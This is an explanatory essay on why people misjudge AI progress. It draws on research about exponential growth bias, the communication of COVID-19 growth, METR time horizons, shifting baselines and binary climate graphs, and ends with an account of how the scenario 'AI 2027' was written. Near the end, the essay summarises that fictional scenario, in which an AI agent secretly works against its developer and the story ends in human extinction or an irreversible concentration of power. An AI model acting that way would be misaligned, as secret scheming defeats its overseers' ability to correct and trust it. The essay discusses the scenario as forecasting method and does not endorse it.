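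Meikle argues that computing power has grown at rates like these, so people should be bad at foreseeing AI. If so, laypeople should expect advanced AI later than experts do, because experts know the trend better. He tested this by giving 388 laypeople the questions that earlier researchers had put to experts. But the laypeople expected it sooner. They thought AI had an even chance of being able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, while the experts' median was 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it must convince a questioner that it is human, laypeople said 2030 and experts said 2040.

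The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017, after several famous AI successes. Meikle also acknowledges that the laypeople may have been closer to the truth. But the result fits the very short public timelines in some later surveys, and it is hard for the theory to explain, because a strong tendency to underestimate growth should have made laypeople's dates later.

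The second half of the dissertation is about motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. Meikle suspected that people might accept that AI was growing fast but reject the conclusion that followed. He split 802 people into two groups. One group chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how quickly computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year. A program then calculated what each person's two answers implied. Someone who had said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Participants in this group then rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

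The average was 4.29. The other group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans, and their average was 4.54. Among those who had picked growth rates of 50% or more, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. People were thus more reluctant to accept the implications of their own answers when humans were the ones being overtaken. But both groups' averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so on average neither group rejected those implications.

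The reluctance may also have been sensible. Many people probably picked their growth rate with little thought, and it is normal to doubt such an assumption when it leads to a startling conclusion. It is also unclear what "600,000 times more intelligent" would mean. The chimpanzee group may have agreed more readily because they believed computers were already ahead of chimpanzees, which would explain the difference without wishful thinking.

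In a cleaner test of wishful thinking, Meikle showed 639 people statements such as "By 2040, the only cars on the road will be self-driving cars." Some read the statement alone, while others also read a pleasant consequence, such as being able to sleep in the car, or an unpleasant one, such as a ban on human drivers. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the statements alone and 4.15 for the pleasant versions, but 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Extra detail alone cannot explain the drop, because the pleasant versions had extra detail too. Meikle then tested whether the two biases were linked, expecting people to underestimate growth more when it led to a bad outcome, but found no link among 909 participants.

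These studies are easy to confuse with a shorter paper with almost the same title, Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting*, which reported two experiments in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024. All the numbers above, and the failed prediction about experts, come from the dissertation. A University of Kansas press release about the paper, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, says that several hundred Americans took part, and that people again rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. In it, Meikle also says that a penny doubled 64 times comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much, which suggests that people who study the bias can still be subject to it.

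On this evidence, people who calculate growth in their heads get it badly wrong, but most people probably do not calculate when they think about AI. Few have seen a trend line to extend, and the GovAI respondents gave the same answers about jobs for 10 years as for 50, which suggests they were not projecting anything forward. A simpler explanation for most of the public's low forecasts is out-of-date knowledge of what AI can do now. Exponential growth bias is more likely to affect people who have looked at a chart and are trying to interpret it.

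### What helped during the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic gave researchers a reason to look for ways to correct this bias, because support for lockdowns depended partly on people understanding how quickly a few cases could become many. Earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth had sometimes reduced the bias a little and sometimes hardly at all.

Describing growth by its doubling time instead of a percentage can make people less likely to underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, surveyed 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, when schools and most shops in Switzerland were closed. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and guessed the number after 30 days. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day, others that they doubled every three days, which is nearly the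 same rate. The right answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 among those who saw the percentage and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. The share who guessed too low was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second.

Asking about time instead of quantity helped even more. When asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, students gave a median answer of 30 days, which is correct. They were also much better at judging the benefit of hand-washing and distancing when asked how many days these measures would gain rather than how many cases they would prevent. The median answer for days gained was 50 when growth was expressed as doubling times, which is correct. The median answer for cases prevented was 82,000, while the true figure was nearly a million.

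Schonger and Sele count an answer as biased only if it underestimates growth, so an overestimate counts as unbiased. Their measure therefore can't show whether a correction makes people more accurate or only more alarmed. The medians in their experiment suggest that accuracy improved too, except for a slow-growing disease, where the median guess was 15,000 cases when growth was described in doubling times, compared with a true figure of 13,000.

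*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies conducted with Americans in the same month. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the growth they described was closer to a straight line than the real growth was. Conservatives did this more than liberals. In the second study, half the participants first read a short text warning that many people forget that the spread speeds up, and saying that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, though still not fully. Participants received the warning and the doubling time together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

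In the third study, participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group answered directly, while the other first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, so that each step was a single doubling. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, or nearly three times as large. People in the corrected groups of both studies also supported social distancing more.

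Higher estimates are not necessarily more accurate, however. Five doublings multiply the number of cases by 32, but that is the right answer only if cases keep doubling for the whole 15 days, and social distancing was meant to prevent that. The step-by-step method helps people see what a growth rate implies, but not whether the rate will last.

Researchers disagree about whether to show exponential growth on a linear or a logarithmic chart. On a linear chart, equal distances up the side represent equal amounts, and exponential growth appears as a curve that suddenly shoots upwards. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the side multiplies the value by the same number, as in 10, 100 and 1,000, so the same growth appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* sets out the case for logarithmic charts, which is that people can just continue the line. This is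 plausible, because Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

However, Alessandro Romano and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans who saw COVID-19 deaths on a logarithmic chart understood the figures less well than those who saw a linear one. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, describe the research as a whole as conflicting. The studies may conflict partly because they asked people to do different things. A reader can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart with just a ruler, but to say what number it reaches, they have to know that each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value. A logarithmic chart can also make an alarming rise look gentle to anyone who doesn't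 read the labels.

These studies suggest ways to explain METR's trend. "Doubling every 3.6 months" should work better than "growing by 900% a year", and asking how long AI will take to reach a given level should work better still. If the trend holds, AI will go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working month, or about 160 hours, in roughly nine months. A writer could also list the steps, from 27 hours to 54, 108 and 216. But the evidence comes from studies about a disease. It was closing the Swiss students' universities and filling the news in both countries, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that this made people unusually ready to learn. Time horizons are also less familiar than case counts, and a reader who works out that AI will reach 216 hours may not know what that implies.

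### When it is reasonable not to extrapolate

In the savings experiments a low answer is wrong, because the bank has promised to pay the interest. The course of an epidemic is less certain, because the virus runs out of people to infect and the public changes its behaviour. Nothing guarantees that AI will keep improving at a particular rate. A person who does not extend the trend in METR's chart may misjudge compound growth, doubt that the trend will last, or think that the chart measures the wrong thing.

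The last of these doubts has the most support. METR's headline figures come from tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks because a computer can mark the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up in AI was mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR has also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

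Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles the companies' own research work. He measured the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He derived METR-style estimates from other benchmark scores, and these were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-world ability grew as fast as the benchmark, it would be only a year and a half behind. Naam's more damaging claim is that real-world ability grows more slowly. Between June and October 2026, he writes, OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and another year of data will make his objection much stronger or weaker.

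The measurements are also uncertain, though this matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for doubt about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A time horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. On the current trend, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so it would hardly change what anyone expects.

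Progress can also accelerate beyond an exponential trend. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. If the estimate is right, even a perfect extrapolation of the earlier exponential trend would have underestimated progress.

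People who refuse to extrapolate also have to say what they expect instead. They might argue that the trend will slow because training data or electricity will run short, or, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly whatever its time horizon. Others can examine those arguments. Someone who expects a time horizon of 51 hours next year because it grew by 24 hours last year is also predicting a slowdown, since the doubling time would have to lengthen from 3.6 months to about 13, but they probably haven't noticed this and so have no reason to offer for it.

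A survey could tell these people apart with two questions. The first would give respondents METR's figures and ask what the time horizon will be in a year if the doubling continues. The correct answer is 270 hours, and anyone who says 51 has made an arithmetic error. The second would ask how likely the doubling is to continue. Someone who answers "270 hours" and "probably not" understands the trend but doubts it will last, so a better chart would not change their mind.

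## How people notice gradual and sudden change

Most people never see a chart of AI progress. They judge how fast AI is changing from what they come across, such as a chatbot that gives better answers than it did last year or a news story about a mathematical proof. How much they notice may depend on whether the change is gradual or sudden. Researchers have studied this mostly in weather, wildlife and fishing, and very little in technology.

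### The boiling frog

In a popular story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, while a frog in slowly heated water sits still until it cooks. Writers have used the story to warn about the Cold War, the loss of civil liberties and climate change. In some stories about AI, people lose control of it just as gradually.

Contrary to the boiling frog story, a frog in slowly warming water gets restless and leaves if it can, while one dropped into boiling water dies. In a 2018 experiment in Brazil, researchers warmed 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container. All 15 got out, at about the same body temperature however fast the heating was. Some nineteenth-century research does support the story. In 1875 the German scientist Carl Fratscher reported that frogs stayed put while he heated the water from 20°C to about 38°C over more than two hours, which is slower than the heating in Brazil. But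 in 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz had found that an intact frog tried to escape at 25°C, and that only a frog without a brain stayed.

Applied to people, the story combines the claims that they don't notice slow change and that they would act if the same change came suddenly. Nearly all the research below is about noticing, but people can notice a change without acting on it.

### Shifting baselines

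The scientific version of the boiling frog story is the shifting baseline, in which people miss slow change because their sense of what is normal changes with it. Daniel Pauly, who studies fisheries, described it in 1995. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes two forms. In generational amnesia, young people take the present as normal because they never knew earlier conditions. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change misjudge its size. Experts can make the same mistake. In 2012 a British conservation committee set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area of the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years, which left out two centuries of decline.

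*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared the views of older and younger people, or of more and less experienced people. In 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they expected a healthier environment or saw more decline. The differences ranged from almost none to very large. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

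The review counted results by direction, ignoring their size and statistical significance. About four-fifths of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, whose work depends on watching the environment, so city dwellers may differ. A gap between age groups does not show which group is right, since older people may remember the past as better than it was.

Generational amnesia is too slow to explain much about AI so far. ChatGPT is only four years old, and every adult has lived without it. If shifting baselines hide AI's progress, they must shift within individual people, over a few years or less.

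### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

Researchers can use social media posts to measure how quickly unusual temperatures stop seeming remarkable. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.18 billion posts that Twitter users in the mainland United States sent between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers identified posts about the weather with a list of weather words and counted them for each county and week. People talk about weather that surprises them, so the count is a rough measure of how unusual a temperature seems.

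Since the 1980s, some counties had grown much warmer at certain times of year, while others had barely changed or had cooled. The researchers could therefore compare people who faced the same unusual temperature but whose counties had different temperature histories, after allowing for rain, cloud, humidity, the season and the number of Twitter users.

In cold places and seasons, people commented more than usual on a week 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average when such weeks were new to them. After experiencing such weeks for more than five years in a row, they no longer did. Hot weeks became unremarkable even faster, though this result is less certain because it comes from a smaller sample of humid places. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

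Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, for example by buying warmer coats. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

People can miss a large change when their baseline for comparison is only a few years old. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather four years before. Every year will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after a century of warming has added 5°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections with high greenhouse gas emissions. In those projections, temperatures in the United States rose greatly over the century but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they fell below it.

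These results show what people choose to post about, and a person can stop posting about the heat and still know that the climate has changed. Moore and colleagues also suspect that floods and wildfires are harder to get used to than changes in average temperature.

The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for AI, because METR's time horizon has recently been growing about tenfold a year. Anyone whose idea of normal is even one year old should find today's systems startling. If people aren't startled, either their baselines are moving much faster than they do for the weather, or they never had a clear idea of what earlier systems could do. The first explanation can't be assumed, because everyone feels the heat but most people have never given a chatbot a task long enough to reveal its limits.

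### A lake that freezes or does not

People might find a shifting baseline harder to ignore if they saw the change as a series of yes-or-no events. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. As *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts, Grace Liu was an undergraduate there when she learned that the lake had not frozen over for several years in a row. Princeton had escaped the dramatic effects of climate change, such as floods and wildfires, but residents missed skating on the lake.

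Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in an experiment, reported in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They recruited 799 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 766 who passed their checks. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw one showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter.

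The researchers made the graphs in 18 pairs. Within each pair, the two had the same correlation with time, which measures how closely the data follow a steady trend. Participants then rated three things from 1 to 10. A later experiment analysed the answers of 235 people who saw records from real places. These were the average ratings:

| What people rated | Townsville: temperature graph | Townsville: lake graph | Real lakes: temperature graph | Real lakes: lake graph |
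|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake freezes | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The second row is surprising because people who had seen only the lake graph thought the temperature had changed more than people who had seen the temperature graph did. The main result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 440 people, and again when they added a trend line to the temperature graph to make the rise obvious. People who saw either graph also gave higher ratings than people who saw no climate data.

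However, graphs with equal correlations are not quite equivalent. Reducing a temperature to "froze" or "did not freeze" discards information, which normally weakens the correlation. If a lake froze whenever the winter average fell below a fixed point, a freezing record with a correlation of 0.47 would usually come from a town whose temperatures had a correlation of nearly 0.6. Participants who inferred more warming from the lake may therefore have been partly right. The comparison is even less equal for the real lakes, because the researchers chose the five with the strongest freezing trends, and the local temperatures may not have had equally strong trends.

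### Why gradual change can look sudden

Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake graph created the illusion of a changepoint, a moment when data shift abruptly from one pattern to another. Their data had no changepoint, because the chance of freezing fell smoothly. They showed new graphs to another 398 people, asked whether any point deviated markedly from the typical pattern, and analysed 392 of the answers. Of those who saw the lake graphs, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperature graphs. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of that point.

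More than half of the temperature group also saw a changepoint, so the illusion, if it is one, can occur without a yes-or-no graph. Some of these people may have been right, because the wording of the question allowed them to count a single unusually warm winter as a deviation from the typical pattern.

People who reported a changepoint also rated the impact of climate change higher than everyone else did (7.6 against 6.7). But among people who saw no changepoint or were unsure, those shown the lake graph still gave higher ratings than those shown the temperature graph (6.9 against 6.5). If the lake group had reported changepoints as rarely as the temperature group, and nothing else had differed, the gap in ratings between the two groups would have shrunk by less than a quarter. The illusion therefore seems to explain a fairly small part of the gap, unless the lake graph also made the changepoints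 that people saw look more dramatic.

Emotion may also be part of the explanation, since losing a skating season is sadder than seeing the average temperature rise. In another study of 200 people, Liu and colleagues kept the same yes-or-no data but labelled it either "froze" and "did not freeze" or above and below 29°F. The emotional labels mattered when the trend was unclear, but not when it was obvious.

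To explain the illusion, the researchers built a mathematical model of someone looking for a changepoint. It uses Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in the light of evidence:

P(δ = i | X) ∝ P(X | δ = i) × P(δ = i)

X is the full data series and δ is the position of the changepoint. The left side is the probability that the changepoint comes after year i, given the data. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(δ = i) is the probability of that changepoint before seeing any data, which the model sets equal for every year. P(X | δ = i) is the probability of getting these data if the change came after year i.

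The calculation first splits the series after the first year. For a lake, it uses one probability of freezing for the years before the split and another for the years after, and works out how probable the actual record would be. It then moves the split forward one year at a time, repeating this step until the end of the series. Finally, it scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose that, over eight winters, a lake froze in the first two, stayed open in the third, froze in the fourth and fifth, and stayed open in the last three. Splitting the record after the fifth winter gives one period in which the lake froze four times out of five and another in which it never froze. If the chance of freezing in each period equals the share of winters in which the lake froze, the probability of this record is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1, or about 8%. A split one winter earlier gives about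 1%. When the results for all possible splits are scaled to add up to 100%, the split after the fifth winter has a probability of about 52%, and no other split has more than 14%. Yet a lake whose chance of freezing fell a little each year could easily produce the same record.

For temperatures, the model assumes that winters vary around one average before the change and another after it, with the same amount of variation throughout. A slightly warmer winter then looks like ordinary variation, and moving the change by a few years barely affects the fit, so the probability of when the change happened is spread over many years. When Liu and colleagues made the model assume much less variation than the data contained, the probability became concentrated in a few years, as it had for the lake.

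They call the model optimal and conclude that the illusion may be inherent in gradual yes-or-no data. This goes too far, because the model assumes that exactly one abrupt change took place and estimates only when it happened. An ideal observer would also have considered a steady trend, which was the actual pattern. The model can therefore explain why people agreed more about the year of the supposed change in the lake, but not why more of them believed there had been one.

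### Does the lake inform or mislead?

The lake graph probably made people less accurate about whether the data contained a sudden shift, which was the only question with a right answer. The results cannot show whether it made them more or less accurate about climate change, because a rating of 7.5 out of 10 for "impact" is neither true nor false. If participants had estimated how many of the next ten winters the lake would freeze, the researchers could have compared their answers with the trend that generated the data.

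The argument for graphing whether a lake froze is that thresholds often matter. Half a degree of warming means little to a skater in a very cold winter, but near the freezing point it decides whether there is any ice. A graph of freezing shows this effect directly, while readers have to infer it from a graph of temperatures. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both graphs together where possible, so that people can see the gradual trend and its effects. This is sensible, but they did not test the combination and don't know whether the stronger impression left by the freezing graph lasts.

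Gradual progress in AI can produce sudden results when a task has a threshold. A program that almost breaks into a bank is useless to an attacker, so the first success matters far more than the improvements that led to it. A mathematical proof is also either complete or not. When OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, AI had done something new, but readers would have been wrong to conclude that it had suddenly become good at mathematics. Its scores on hard mathematics problems had been rising for a long time.

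### When people decide that something has changed

People also see a change in someone's opinion as larger when it switches between negative and positive. *Perceiving Attitude Change* (Bechler, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) reported six main experiments and several supplementary ones with 2,880 people in total. Participants judged a move from a negative attitude to a positive one as larger than an equal move from negative to less negative, or from positive to more positive. They found a change of side easier to understand, which made it seem larger. By the same logic, a friend who goes from mildly excited about AI to mildly worried may seem to have changed more than one who goes from mild worry to dread.

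Everyday life seldom has such clear lines, so people have to decide when a few bad months have become a lasting decline. *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, by the University of Chicago psychologist Ed O'Brien, reviews research on these decisions. One of the main findings is that people need less evidence to conclude that something has got worse than that it has improved. *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*, by Jacobs, describes ten studies that O'Brien and Nadav Klein published in 2017. In one, 239 people said how many signs it would take to convince them of a lasting change, such as how many poor games would show that a good athlete was in decline. They wanted fewer signs of decline than of improvement. In another, 500 people saw the same ambiguous graph of the American economy. Those told it showed a decline were more likely to see a real trend than those told it showed an improvement.

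If this carries over to AI, people who see each advance as a threat would probably be quicker than people who welcome it to accept that AI has really changed. But they would also be quicker to believe in changes that had not happened, so they would not be better informed.

A pass mark can also make people overlook progress that falls short of it. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* (O'Brien, 2022) reported 14 experiments with 10,556 people. In the first, 401 people compared pairs such as two manufacturers that were trying to pollute less. One member of each pair had a better improvement score, and participants could call it superior or say that the two were no different. When both scores were low, 85% chose the better one, but only 55% did when they also learned that both scores fell below a pass mark. A pass mark made little difference when both had passed.

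The debate about AGI has a pass mark of this kind. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on one scale of progress towards AGI, but both fell short, so someone who only wants to know whether AGI has arrived could dismiss the improvement. However, O'Brien's explanation may not apply here. His participants were judging people and organisations with faults to correct, and dismissed those that fell short partly out of doubt that they were seriously trying, a doubt hardly anyone would have about a test score.

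People are poor at weighing evidence of change even when there is no line to cross. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students watched a computer draw balls from a bin that gave mostly red ones. The computer might switch at any time to a bin that gave mostly blue. The students knew how likely a switch was and how reliable the colours were, and after each ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. After two blue balls in a row, the correct estimate is 17% if switches are rare and the colours are unreliable, but more than 90% if switches are common and the colours are reliable. The students paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these conditions, so they tended to over-react when the situation was stable and the evidence poor, and to under-react when the situation was unstable and the evidence good. Twenty rounds with feedback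 helped only modestly.

AI changes often, so people who follow reliable test results risk under-reacting. But many people rely on viral videos and company announcements, which are poor evidence and push them towards over-reacting. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the whole public to err in the same direction.

### The AI effect and the arrival of ChatGPT

Baselines can shift for technology as well as for nature. People stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it, which researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." If people stop counting each achievement as soon as it is familiar, AI will always seem to have achieved very little.

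Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024), in *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, tried to show the effect with a November 2023 poll of 1,527 American adults. Only 31% considered navigation apps to be AI, with 38% for translation tools and 39% for spelling and grammar checkers, compared with 61% for chatbots and 58% for humanoid robots that can hold a conversation.

The pattern fits the theory, since the older and more familiar tools scored lowest. But the poll ran only once, so it cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Perhaps most people never thought of a spelling checker as AI. To demonstrate the effect, pollsters would have to ask the same question for years and see whether the figure for chatbots falls as they become ordinary.

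Moving the goalposts can also be reasonable. People once assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. When a program that could only play chess beat the world champion, they were right to conclude that chess requires less intelligence than they had thought. This reasoning becomes a mistake when someone repeats it for every task in turn and never notices how many tasks machines can now do.

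ChatGPT is the obvious example of gradual progress that the public experienced as sudden. Programmers had been able to use OpenAI's language models since 2020, and the models had been improving steadily. In November 2022 the company released a free web page where anyone could type questions to one. Access changed more abruptly than ability did. Easier access also caused the later jump in the use of "thinking" models.

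In Pew's yearly poll, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release. It was no higher in 2026, although AI had improved far more since 2023 than in the year before. This is consistent with people reacting to visible thresholds and missing steady progress. But it is weak evidence, because the question does not measure how worried people are, and a yearly poll cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened in 2023, including the warnings about extinction.

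None of the experiments described above tested how people perceive progress in a technology, so the conclusions about AI are extrapolated from experiments with lakes, temperatures and coloured balls. Researchers could easily run a direct test by showing one group a chart of METR's time horizon and another a yearly record of whether AI could complete a task that takes a person a full working day. Both groups would then predict next year's result and say whether progress had been steady or sudden. Their answers could be checked for accuracy, so the test would show whether the yes-or-no format made people better informed or only made them more impressed by the progress.

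### The belief that change has never been faster

People can also overestimate how unusual the change around them is. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, a 2019 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, collects examples. It quotes the historian Henry Adams, who saw a huge electrical generator in Paris in 1900 and felt his "historical neck broken" by totally new forces. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler wrote that the changes under way were probably bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In 2014 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee said much the same about digital technology.

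ITIF argues that all this is mostly an illusion. People notice the few things that change quickly, such as their phones, and overlook the many that hardly change. UXPA's *Experiencing Change*, a 2009 essay by L. Santos in a magazine for designers, adds that people remember the changes they lived through but not earlier ones, which could be enormous. In the 1840s the electric telegraph cut the time to send a one-page message from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Santos suggests judging an invention by how much life differed just before and just after it. By that standard email, which replaced the telephone and the fax machine, changed less than the telegraph did.

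This error has the same source as the shifting baseline. A person who treats their own recent past as normal will miss slow changes within it and overlook how much changed before it. The same person may hardly notice that their chatbot has improved since last year and also believe that nothing like AI has ever happened before.

Such claims can be true even though they have a long history. ITIF's own figures suggest Adams was right. Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926, and over roughly the same period they gained electric lighting, aeroplanes and the assembly line. Steady exponential growth would also make every generation right in one sense. If something doubles every decade, each decade adds as much as all the earlier ones combined, so the latest increase is always the largest so far.

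ITIF argued against acceleration by citing slow growth in patents and productivity, and the time households took to buy new products. Those figures mostly measure how technology spreads, and a technology can improve rapidly for years before they change. The data also predate ChatGPT. Adams had only his impression of a generator, whereas someone who says today that AI is speeding up can cite dated test results, and a sceptic can check whether the tests measure anything that matters.

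## How AI scenarios are written

Some writers try to give people a feel for fast AI progress before it happens by telling the next few years as a story. The best-known result is a scenario forecast, a dated, detailed story of one possible future offered as a prediction to be checked. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents to do AI research, and each agent speeds up work on the next. China steals one of them. By September 2027 the newest, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview with lead author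 Daniel Kokotajlo, describes one ending as human extinction and the other as an irreversible concentration of power.

### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo had tried the method four years earlier, for a workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending.

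Writing forwards in time also made Daniel Kokotajlo think about consequences he would otherwise have missed. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that once his story had millions of people talking to chatbots, he had to ask how the chatbots would answer questions about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that users would then demand more personality.

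The drawback is that every step rests on the ones before it. The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)

The probability that a whole scenario comes true is the probability of the first period's events multiplied by the probability of each later period's events, given that the earlier ones have happened. *AI 2027* has 15 dated entries before it splits. If each had an 80% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance of getting all 15 right would be about 3.5%. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Sun that the exact story is extremely unlikely and that he hopes only for broad similarities.

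A story built from best guesses will also contain too few surprises. If there is a 10% chance of a financial crisis each year, the best guess for any single year is that there won't be one, but the chance of at least one over ten years is 65%. Kokotajlo and colleagues neatly work around this in one place. In their scenario, AI rises to second place on the American administration's list of priorities in February 2027, and they explain in a footnote that first place belongs to whatever crisis is going on at the time.

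### War games, comments and a rewrite

The 2021 story took Kokotajlo roughly two months of half-time work, while *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, then the next, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again, many times. For the technical parts, they extended trends in computing power and AI test scores, and published the calculations in separate supplements.

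When Kokotajlo's team reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped writing and played war games, in which each person takes the role of a government, a company or an AI and pursues its interests. They ran about 25 of these exercises. In one, the players used advanced AI to design a working lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made it much easier to agree on one. The president also used the lie detector to test the loyalty of his own people, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before. A writer working alone can make every character do what the plot needs, which is harder when other people are playing the characters.

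More than 100 people commented on the draft, including dozens of experts on AI technology and policy. They could help less with political predictions. An early draft predicted that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would become law, but it never did. Kokotajlo asked people who worked in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election. None of them knew, but he still picked a winner. Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining without changing the events the others had planned.

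The authors wrote the first ending, in which the company races ahead, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then wanted a more hopeful alternative that started from roughly the same situation, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this was harder because they were trying to get to a good outcome. Their approach to the second ending was closer to the backward writing Kokotajlo had criticised. Repeated redrafting also leaves some room for backward writing, since authors who can discard a draft may discard one whose ending they find implausible.

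The title *AI 2027* leads readers to think the authors expected AGI by that year. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median can fall after the most likely year because AGI might take much longer than expected, and the combined probability of all the later years can outweigh that of the early ones. No rewrite could fully prevent the misunderstanding, because a story has to be set at a particular time and can't present the whole range as a forecast can. The authors at first explained the difference only in a footnote, then added a clearer note to the introduction in November 2025.

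### Dates and numbers

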